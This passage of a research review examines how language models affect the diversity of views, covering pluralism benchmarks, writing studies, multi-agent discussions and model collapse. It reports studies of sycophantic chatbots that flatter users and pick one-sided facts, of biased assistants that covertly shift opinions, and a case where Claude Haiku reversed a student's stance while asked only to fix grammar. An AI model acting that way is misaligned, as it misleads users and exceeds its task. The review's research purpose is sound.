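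An answer can favour neither party and still represent hardly anyone, for example by offering one bland compromise. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models rated as more neutral in an earlier study tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison included only seven models, so this correlation could easily be due to chance.

To avoid repeating the survey for every new model, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in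 people's ratings. The automated version is therefore not yet reliable for ranking models.

Counting viewpoints automatically is also difficult. In tests with *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, language models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text. An automated judge that overcounts in this way could credit a model with several viewpoints when it had only reworded one.

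*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) combines Overton coverage with the claim-based approach. It splits people's responses to a question into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A benchmark of neutral questions may therefore overstate the range of views people see when they mention their own opinion.

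### Survey answers and free text

Most tests of distributional pluralism use opinion polls. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice poll question and compare its distribution over the options with the distribution of people's answers. Two widely used collections are GlobalOpinionQA, which has results by country, and OpinionQA, which has them by demographic group.

The model's distribution of answers depends on how the researcher obtains it. The researcher can read off the probability of each answer's first token, sample many answers, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods are not interchangeable. Sampled answers also depend on the temperature. A split between "yes" and "no" may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than any knowledge of how people disagree.

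A more serious objection is that forced choices poorly predict what a model writes when it can answer freely. Peter and colleagues cite 2024 work by Paul Röttger and others, which found that models gave vastly different results when the wording changed or when open questions replaced multiple choice. A model forced to choose may pick "yes" to the driving charge every time, but explain both sides when a user asks for advice. The poll would then show extreme one-sidedness that no ordinary user would see. Polls are still a fair test of models that researchers use to simulate survey respondents, because those models have to pick an option.

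Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured distributions in free text, using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. The reviews were written by 2017, before people could have had a chatbot write them. For each book, they clustered the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into aspects, such as complaints about the ending. They then measured what share of these aspects appeared at least once in a model's reviews, and how far the model's mix of aspects diverged from the mix in a separate set of human reviews.

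They also sorted whole reviews into five types according to the aspects each one combined. The table compares two of the five models they tested, with a plain prompt and with prompts that told the model to write as different people:

| Reviews written by | Aspects covered | Divergence from the human mix | Review types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 41.4% | 0.33 | 35.9% |
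| GPT-4.1 mini, as different people | 65.5% | 0.26 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.22 | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, as different people | 97.9% | 0.12 | 33.8% |
| Other human reviewers | – | – | 97.6% |

When writing as different people, Gemini 2.5 mentioned almost everything that human reviewers mention, but in different proportions, and it still underrepresented rarer aspects. The divergence of 0.12 somewhat overstates the gap, because two sets of human reviews would also diverge to some extent.

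The ranking reverses in the last column, where Gemini covered fewer types of review than GPT-4.1 mini despite covering more aspects. This suggests that Gemini's reviews resembled one another, even though together they touched on nearly every aspect. However, the types depend on how many sentences a review has on each aspect, so some may reflect length as much as opinion.

The aspects also don't correspond exactly to stances. The researchers formed them with sentence embeddings, and at least one cluster mixed praise for a book with doubt about why people praise it. Sentiment, measured separately on a scale from −1 to 1, is a clearer sign of missing opinions. On a subset of ten books, human reviews averaged 0.03 and GPT-4.1 mini's averaged 0.92 with the plain prompt. When the model wrote as different people, its average fell only to 0.66, so its reviews would still give readers far fewer unfavourable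 opinions than Goodreads does.

Book reviews are very different from public policy, so a benchmark that compares free-text political answers with a representative sample of opinion would be more useful. Research on Overton pluralism has a similar gap. Wu and Bodhwani could classify 29 studies by both goal and population. Four of these tested Overton pluralism, and none of the four examined the views within a particular country or demographic group.

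### When models should agree

Everyone who asks for the capital of France should get the same answer. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variety is good or bad depends on the task's purpose. Models should converge on facts and safe behaviour, but vary when people want ideas or when the answers are supposed to represent a diverse population. The wording can differ in all these cases, as it might between two explanations of the same theorem.

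A single question can require both consistent facts and a range of options. If someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, every answer should give the same safe limits on a drug's dose, but a good answer also presents a range of treatments. A single diversity score for the whole answer would rise if the model invented new dosages. A better measure would score the claims about doses for accuracy and the list of treatments for coverage.

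For opinions, the simplest safeguard is to compare a model with people instead of with the maximum possible variety. Suppose 95% of people support free school meals and 5% oppose them, so the effective number of stances is 1.2. A model that split its answers evenly would reach 2 and look more diverse, but its distance from public opinion would be 0.45. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a concentrated set of answers may be entirely appropriate when the population strongly agrees.

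They also recommend reporting validity alongside coverage. Validity is the share of a model's viewpoints that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold four views and a model lists those four plus six that nobody holds or considers defensible, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 40%. If only coverage were reported, a model could improve its score just by listing more positions. The Wikipedia comparison by Wright and colleagues filters facts in a similar way, counting only claims that also appear in an article. This removes many invented claims, along with some true ones that Wikipedia lacks.

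Neither safeguard determines which questions are open. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use a definition from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* under which an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition counts popular mistakes as reasonable. If a third of a country believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a model would score higher on coverage by presenting that belief as a respectable view than by leaving it out. For such questions, researchers have to remove the factual claims before measuring the range of opinion, so that a model can report what people believe about the vaccine without losing marks for saying it is safe.

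## What repeated use of language models does to people's views and writing

Language models could change people's views in two opposite ways. If millions of people ask one model about the driving charge and get much the same answer, their views may converge on it. A model could also adapt to its users and repeat each user's existing view, which would leave the population as divided as before, or more so. Dhingra links the first problem to training that averages over many people's preferences, and the second to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users.

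These two routes affect different terms of the person–viewpoint decomposition. Suppose Ana and Ben support the charge, Cara and Dan oppose it, and each of them normally gets 75% of their arguments from their own side. If "for" and "against" are the only viewpoints, the terms are:

| What people hear | $H(V)$ | $H(V \mid U)$ | $I(U;V)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model: 75% from their own side | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
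| The same slanted answers: 75% in favour for everyone | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Their own view back: 95% from their own side | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| The same balanced answers for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When everyone gets the same slanted answers, population diversity falls and the differences between people disappear. When a model returns each user's own view, population diversity stays at 1 bit, but people hear less variety and differ more from one another. In the last row, the differences between people also disappear, but everyone hears more variety than before. Evidence that people are converging is therefore not enough to show that they have lost anything.

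### Writing with and without a model

To test the first route, researchers usually assign people at random to write with or without a model's help. They give everyone the same prompt, turn each text into an embedding and compare the two groups by the average similarity between different people's texts within each group. Thirty writers form 435 pairs, and treating these as 435 separate observations will make the result look far more certain than it is. It is safer to shuffle the writers between the groups many times and see how often chance produces as large a difference.

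Padmakumar and He ran one of the first such experiments in 2023, as described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026). People wrote argumentative essays without a model, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT than with the base model, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in idea generation in 2024. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), users of a language model felt more productive, but their ideas converged with those of other users.

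In the best-known early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, one could request a three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Readers who did not know which writers had help rated the five-idea group's stories 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those from people who worked alone.

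The researchers measured similarity by comparing each story with the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with five. Scores in the unaided group spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 11% and 9% of that range. A range depends entirely on the highest and lowest scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, though, a range of 8.1 points among 95 unaided writers would imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the increases would be about half a standard deviation.

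Later work supports a smaller effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. A conference version of the paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than when they could answer almost anything. Policy questions are more like defined problems, but most of these studies were about creativity, so they are only indirect evidence about viewpoints.

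### Essays that change sides

Two studies from 2026 looked at opinions more directly. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of these 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 used it more.

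The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in a plot of the embeddings, while the light users' essays were spread out much like those of unaided writers. Heavy users were also 68.9% more likely than unaided writers to stay neutral. This is a relative increase, so if a hypothetical 40% of unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of heavy users' essays would be.

The comparison isn't fully randomised, because participants decided how much to use the model. People with no strong opinion about money may be the most willing to let a model write the essay, in which case the heavy users would have been more neutral even without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect of heavy use.

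In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Human revisions moved the essays' embeddings by small amounts in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction. A smaller average distance between the models' revisions than between the human ones would be better evidence of homogenisation than a common direction, because essays that all move in the same direction by the same amount stay equally far apart.

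The individual edits are more troubling than the plots. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Embeddings could easily miss such a reversal.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used human readers. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote about three political proposals, such as changes to healthcare or immigration policy. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in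 63% of cases.

More than 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, and rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. Yet AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes they judged. The standard deviation of perceived confidence, for instance, fell from 24.1 to 20.5, mainly because AI made hesitant writers sound confident and had little effect on those who already did.

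The positions people express can become more extreme while their writing style becomes more similar. If Ana and Cara both use the same model to argue their cases, they may sound equally confident, clear and optimistic while seeming further apart on the driving charge. A study could find homogenisation or polarisation in this case, depending on whether it measured only style or only stance.

AI made essays more neutral in the American study and more extreme in the British one, probably because every writer in the British study gave the model a stance to defend, whereas heavy users in the American study could leave that choice to the model. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Neither study shows that the writers themselves became more neutral or more extreme.

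### Assistants that favour one side

Experiments with deliberately biased assistants measure the writers' own attitudes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people who had the assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it, and most did not notice its bias. Their answers in a later attitude survey also moved towards its position.

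The strongest follow-up is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, the assistant suggested short continuations in favour of standardised testing in schools, which writers could accept with the tab key. Their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without the assistant (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

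A third group in that experiment read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less, so information alone can't explain the whole effect. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a possible mechanism called reactive writing, in which people stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones on the screen. This could affect even people who reject a suggestion, because they have still spent time thinking about it.

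The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, but not in the control group. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no detectable difference.

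This is strong evidence that an assistant can change opinions in one sitting, but as with the feed experiment on X, a shift in the average doesn't show whether people became more alike. If everyone moved a fifth of the way towards the assistant's position, for example, they would become more alike, because the standard deviation of their opinions would fall by a fifth. Reporting the spread of opinions alongside the average would show whether they converged.

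The population effect also depends on who uses which assistant. If Ana chooses one that favours the driving charge and Cara chooses one that opposes it, the same mechanism moves their views further apart. The models people use every day are also less one-sided than those in the experiments. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes most larger models as leaning slightly left on average, but notes that a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

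### One-sided questions

The second route can begin with the user's question. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) assigned 115 Americans to ordinary web search, a GPT-4 chatbot that answered from the same documents, or a version of the chatbot that cited its sources. Each participant researched a disputed policy, such as cancelling student debt, by making at least three queries. For each topic, there were 18 documents in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

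The researchers labelled each query as consistent with the person's existing view, inconsistent with it or neutral, and calculated

$$\text{confirmatory querying} = \frac{\text{consistent queries} - \text{inconsistent queries}}{\text{all queries}}$$

Someone who asks three consistent questions and two inconsistent ones scores 20%. People asked more one-sided questions with the conversational system than with web search. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot an opinion, and a chatbot that reinforced the user's view made the questions even more one-sided.

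These scores measure what people asked for, which can differ from what they were shown. In the first experiment, the chatbot retrieved documents regardless of their stance and had instructions to stay neutral. Cara might ask only about the harm a charge would do to shops and still receive an answer that mentions cleaner air. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a neutral chatbot could expose people to a wider range of views, because it combines several articles and doesn't let people skip the ones they dislike.

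How repeated use affects people's views depends partly on how much the model adapts to them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that a chatbot will probably agree whether you ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Past conversations can add to this tendency, as the title of *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) indicates.

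A model can also adapt to a discussion instead of to its user. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined political comments before and after the release of ChatGPT. Comments with signs of AI help moved from their writers' usual politics towards the stance of the post they answered, and became less hostile towards the other side. Threads could therefore become both more one-sided and more polite. The evidence is observational, and signs such as longer and more predictable wording can't prove that a particular comment involved a model.

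### Chatbots that agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes, with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect, but people preferred the agreeable ones and considered them unbiased. The agreeable chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused most of the shift in attitudes, while their validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore still reinforce a view by presenting facts from only one side.

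*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic model about a personal dispute made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The largest test of ordinary chatbot advice suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

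The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. The gap between them shrank at least marginally significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew in one. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices converged less, but they did not end up significantly further apart than without any chatbot.

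Much of the conflict with the other experiments comes from differences in what was compared. The study of personal disputes compared a sycophantic model with one designed not to be, so it doesn't show how either would affect people compared with using no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that the standard models in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues had no effect on attitudes. The only models that sometimes did were those instructed to agree or disagree.

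### How agreeable advice can still moderate

With 163 supporting arguments for every 100 opposing ones, 38% of the arguments people heard went against their leaning. That is one-sided compared with an even split, but the proper null baseline is what people would have considered on their own. If Ana would otherwise have thought almost entirely of reasons to support the driving charge, a sycophantic chatbot could still broaden her view.

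The effect also depends on how much people trust agreement. Suppose Ana thinks the charge has a 60% chance of reducing traffic, and Cara thinks it has a 40% chance. The chatbot gives each of them arguments for her own side, and both treat every argument as twice as likely to come up if it supports the correct answer.

| Arguments heard | Ana | Cara | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
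| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 85 points |

If they knew that the chatbot would have found such arguments whatever the truth was, neither should change her mind at all. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people make roughly this allowance for ordinary sycophancy, and so still learn from the useful information. The chatbot did improve accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. But people can't allow for a slant they don't expect, which would explain why extra sycophancy weakened the convergence. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even an ideally rational person can become overconfident through repeated exchanges with a sycophantic chatbot.

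Other studies found either moderation or no change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 chatbot conversations about policy with earlier deliberative polls, in which people give their opinions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. The gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 in the polls but showed no detectable change in the chatbot conversations, where it rose by 0.03, well within chance.

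Chatbots can affect people's views more when researchers design them to do so. In an experiment by Walter, described in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), people talked to GPT-4o for six minutes about a divisive issue. A version instructed to encourage moderate views reduced ideological polarisation, but only among some participants, and had a modest effect on affective polarisation. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that when a chatbot disagreed with people, those with moderate views were easier to persuade and some with extreme views held firmly to them. This conclusion comes from reading the conversations, so it is a hypothesis rather than a measured effect.

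### One session or many

Nearly all of these experiments measured people immediately after one session. Walter, an exception, found a weaker but still detectable effect a month after the six-minute conversation. However, the lasting effect of one conversation is different from the effect of many.

Suppose Ana talks to a language model once a week, each conversation moves her attitude by 0.1 standard deviations, and she keeps a constant share of her total shift from one week to the next. Her long-run shift, measured just after a conversation, is 0.1 divided by 1 minus that share. This is 0.1 standard deviations if she keeps none of the shift, 0.2 if she keeps half, and 1 if she keeps 90%. A single-session experiment would measure 0.1 in all three cases.

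Repeated exposure has been easiest to study with simple judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer in about 33% of cases, and their own judgements became more biased over time. But the experiment consisted of quick trials, and people have more reason to defend a political opinion than a guess about faces.

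Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a long-term test of homogenised writing in *When ChatGPT is gone*. They assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. All the students worked without it on the first and seventh days, and again about a month later.

| Average similarity between answers | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
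| Day 1, nobody used it | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 30, nobody used it | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Students given ChatGPT were more creative while they had it, but once they lost access they mostly did no better than the other students. Their answers were still more alike on day 30. The sample was small, and the final test asked only for uses of a sponge. The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that homogenisation persists, but Dolan (2026) cautions in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that these come from few studies. No comparable experiment has tracked political viewpoints through months of ordinary use.

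Data on how often people use AI can't establish what repeated use does to their views. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount flattery. But they might already have been better at discounting it before they used a chatbot.

### A panel study that could answer the question

A panel study measures the same people several times. To separate the two routes, it would need at least four randomly assigned groups:

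| Group | What its members use for several months |
|---|---|
| Control | No chatbot for news, politics or writing about them |
| Shared | One model without memory of past conversations |
| Adapted | The same model with a memory of the user |
| Swapped | The same model with another participant's memory |

Comparing the shared group with the control group measures the effect of using a common model. Comparing the adapted group with the shared group measures what personalisation adds, and the swapped group tests whether that effect depends on the memory being the user's own. The study should repeat these comparisons with several models, because results from only one can't show whether people converge on that model's views or on views that most models share.

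Researchers would survey everyone twice before the study begins, monthly while it runs and again after half of each chatbot group has lost access. In every survey, people would rate the same policies and write a short argument about each without help. Keeping the topics the same helps researchers avoid mistaking a change in people's interests for a change in their stance. A separate question could let people choose what to write about, to measure changes in the topics they choose.

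For each policy, let $G_t$ be the average rating of people who began in favour minus that of people who began against, in wave *t*. The effect of a chatbot on the gap is

$$\tau_t = (G_t^{\text{chatbot}} - G_0^{\text{chatbot}}) - (G_t^{\text{control}} - G_0^{\text{control}})$$

A negative value means the chatbot drew the two sides together, and a positive value means it drove them apart. The first survey should determine who counts as in favour, and the second should supply $G_0$. People who give an unusually supportive answer once tend to answer closer to the middle next time, so if one survey served both purposes, this shift would look like moderation.

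Researchers can't tell from the gap whether people converged on the model's stance or on a better-informed middle, so the study also has to report the average and spread of opinions. Researchers could use conversation logs to count the opposing arguments each person received. With stance labels for those arguments, they could calculate $H(V \mid U)$ and $I(U;V)$ within each topic and check whether exposure changed before opinions did.

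The hardest part would be keeping people in their groups. If 40% of the control group used a chatbot anyway and 10% of a chatbot group never opened theirs, the groups would differ in use by only 50 percentage points. A true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would then be measured as about 0.1. Researchers would still have to compare the groups as assigned, because people who drop out or ignore the rules probably differ from those who comply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups in a single wave, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each, compared with about 400 if everyone complied.

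## When models learn from or talk to other models

One language model's output can become another's input without any person reading it. When models discuss a question, each reply goes straight into the next model's prompt. Over a longer period, model-generated text posted online ends up in the training data of later models. Either loop could reduce the variety of views in circulation.

### Twenty-five agents and four political questions

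*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, November 2026) reports discussions among 25 language-model agents about abortion, climate policy, immigration and whether a country's politics should move to the left. In each discussion, all the agents ran on the same small open model, but each had its own role, such as nurse or shop owner, and its own starting stance. Stances ran in seven steps from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). Twelve agents began on each side and one began neutral.

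Each discussion lasted ten rounds. In every round after the first, each agent read what its neighbours had just written and replied in two or three sentences. The researchers tried three networks. In one, every agent read all the others. In the other two, agents read six or seven others on average, arranged either in a ring with a few shortcuts or in two loosely connected clusters. A separate model assigned a stance to each reply, and the researchers measured diversity as the variance of the 25 stances. The model's labels agreed fairly well with a human annotator's (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.78), although they tended to be slightly too extreme.

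The best feature of the design is its null baseline. The same agents also spent ten rounds alone, reading only their own previous reply. The average variance was 0.573 in the first round, which all conditions shared, and then fell:

| Condition | Variance in round 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.324 | 44% |
| Ring with shortcuts | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two clusters | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.075 | 86% |

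Agents that ran alone lost almost half of their diversity, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. Without these solo runs, the groups' whole loss of diversity would have looked like an effect of discussion. The prompts may explain part of the solo loss, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance. Discussion did reduce diversity further, since groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs.

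In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side, and in 21 of those runs all 25 agents held the same extreme stance. Agents that averaged one another's stances would have ended up near neutral. Instead, the average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups, while it fell to 0.60 among solo agents.

Groups can disagree with one another even when the variance within each group is low, since some could end up strongly in favour of more immigration and others strongly against it.

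The evidence about network structure is weaker. Groups in which every agent read every other agent lost more diversity than groups arranged in a ring, but their agents also had four times as many neighbours. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured diversity using the stances that agents declared for themselves.

### What delayed convergence

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways of slowing the loss by changing how the agents exchanged arguments:

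| Strategy | Variance in round 10 | Average round by which variance had halved | Runs in which it halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 2.8 | 105 of 108 |
| Private reply before the public one | 0.179 | 3.9 | 89 of 108 |
| Observation from the agent's own role first | 0.187 | 3.6 | 84 of 108 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 4.0 | 91 of 108 |

Each strategy added about one round. Order-balanced debate, the most elaborate, hid the agents' names, merged near-identical arguments and brought back recent arguments for a side that had almost vanished. Each agent answered twice, with the order of the two sides reversed the second time, and its stance changed only if both answers moved in the same direction. No group reached complete consensus under this strategy, and only five ended up entirely on one side.

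I would not read too much into that success. A rule that rejects many changes of stance will preserve variance even if the agents have no better reasons for their views. The rule also relied on the same scoring model that the researchers used to measure the result. They acknowledge that a strategy may just make agents less responsive to arguments. They recommend collecting the agents' judgements before any discussion, because about two thirds of the groups' total loss had already occurred by the second round.

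### Counting independent votes

Developers often use panels of models to check answers, on the theory that several models are unlikely to make the same mistake. How much a panel adds depends on the correlation between its members. If each of *n* votes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the average vote has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big)}{n}$$

The average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

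$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is a count of votes, unlike the effective number of categories in a feed.

| Correlation | 9 models | 25 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The third row uses the correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found among nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. At this correlation, adding more models could not raise the panel above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 effective votes.

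The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. Nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Panels of people had more effective votes, between 4.0 and 5.8. However, Kohli estimated this range by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers, without tracking individual annotators.

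Choosing models from different companies helps only to a limited extent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found a clearer benefit, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge.

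A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

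Political questions usually have no correct answer, so a researcher would have to calculate *r* from the models' stances across many questions. Discussion would tend to raise *r*. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.8, a panel of 25 agents would go from 7.4 effective votes to 1.2, and their agreement would be little more informative than one agent's answer.

### Two models with nothing to discuss

Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, gave the models no roles and no question. They gave one model an opening sentence, passed its continuation to another, and continued the exchange for 25 turns, with each model replying once per turn. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. One that began with train stations at night turned into a list of local places the writer liked to go, from the grocery store to the auto parts store.

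This is weak evidence about opinions. Both were base models of 12 to 13 billion parameters with no instruction to hold a conversation, and each saw only the other's latest output. Replies were cut off after 50 tokens, often mid-sentence, and a model that receives half a list will probably continue it. The researchers also didn't test each model continuing its own text, which might have produced the same loops. The measures track repeated wording and meaning, not stance.

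### How rare views disappear from training data

The second loop runs through training. The damage that model-written text does to later models is usually called "model collapse", but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Some concern a model's average error on human text, and others concern the loss of rare material, which matters more for viewpoints.

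A view can disappear even if every model copies views perfectly. Suppose there are 100 texts about the driving charge, one of which argues for charging only lorries. A model writes 100 new texts, each repeating the view of an old text chosen at random, and the next model learns only from the new ones. The chance that none of the new texts mentions the lorry proposal is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If that happens, the view can't come back, because no later model is trained on a text that contains it.

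| Texts with the view, out of 100 | Lost after one generation | Lost after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | about 84% |
| 5 | 0.6% | about 40% |
| 20 | practically 0% | about 2% |

Rare views disappear because their numbers fluctuate by chance, and a view that reaches zero can't return. This happens even though the copying isn't biased against rare views and the expected share of the lorry proposal stays at 1% throughout. A real model that favours common answers would lose rare views faster.

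Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in this kind of model, the time until only one view is left is proportional to the number of texts times the initial entropy. With 100 texts split evenly between two stances, this takes about 139 generations on average. With as much text as there is on the internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. But a large collection mainly protects common views. A view that appears in only one text has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, whether the collection has a hundred texts or a million.

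### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) focuses on what people know rather than how well models perform. It defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and worth looking for. By this definition, society can lose knowledge that is still archived if nobody thinks it is worth looking for.

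In Peterson's simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose between a sample from the full range of knowledge and an AI sample that, by default, leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. When the AI sample cost 20% less, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there was no discount. The effect was minimal when the cut-off was two standard deviations.

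People in the simulation could also notice that rare knowledge had become valuable and pay extra for it. The faster they learned this, the less severe the collapse in knowledge was. The narrowing got progressively worse only if each new generation mistook the knowledge it inherited for the full range.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* uses "knowledge collapse" for a different mechanism, in which people who rely on AI advice put less effort into learning and so contribute less to shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which the first paper did not measure.

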